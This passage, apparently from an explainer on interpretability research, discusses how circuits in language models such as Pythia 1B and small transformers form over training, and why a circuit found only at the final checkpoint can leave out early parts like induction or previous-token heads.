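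Stars mark the target values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Learning either strategy lowers the loss, but because $\mu$ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring it to zero. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, so $d$ takes longer to learn. The model first learns $a$, $b$ and $c$. As $d$ slowly grows, it uses the same $b$ and $c$, and $a$ falls back to zero.

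The model also suggested that the early strategy would survive if it were as good as the late one. In the original data, the picture in the context and the final picture showed the same character in different handwriting, which made them harder to match. When Singh and colleagues used identical pictures, the context strategy persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. Small details of the training data can therefore affect whether an early part survives.

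### What a final checkpoint leaves out

A circuit identified from the final checkpoint alone may leave out the parts that allowed it to form. In the finished Pythia 1B, the layer-15 head that once carried about half of the agreement signal scores 3.9%, so a search for important heads would probably discard it. In the picture task, the finished model no longer has the previous-token attention that completed its first working circuit.

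A part can also stay in the circuit after losing one of its functions. In the 2024 clamping study by Singh and colleagues, the first-layer heads stopped improving predictions directly but remained in the circuit. Olsson and colleagues warned in 2022 that much could change inside a model while its gain from context stays constant, so they considered their case for induction heads stronger when the heads form than at the end of training.

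A part that formed early was not necessarily needed for later parts to form. The layer-13 route might have formed at the same time without the layer-15 head. Yin and Steinhardt had reason to suspect from their checkpoints that induction heads help function-vector heads form, but it took a new training run to show that few strong induction heads are required.

Searching for the circuit from scratch at every checkpoint, as Xu does, would identify parts that mattered early and later disappeared. Researchers could then withhold each part in a new training run to see whether the finished circuit still forms.
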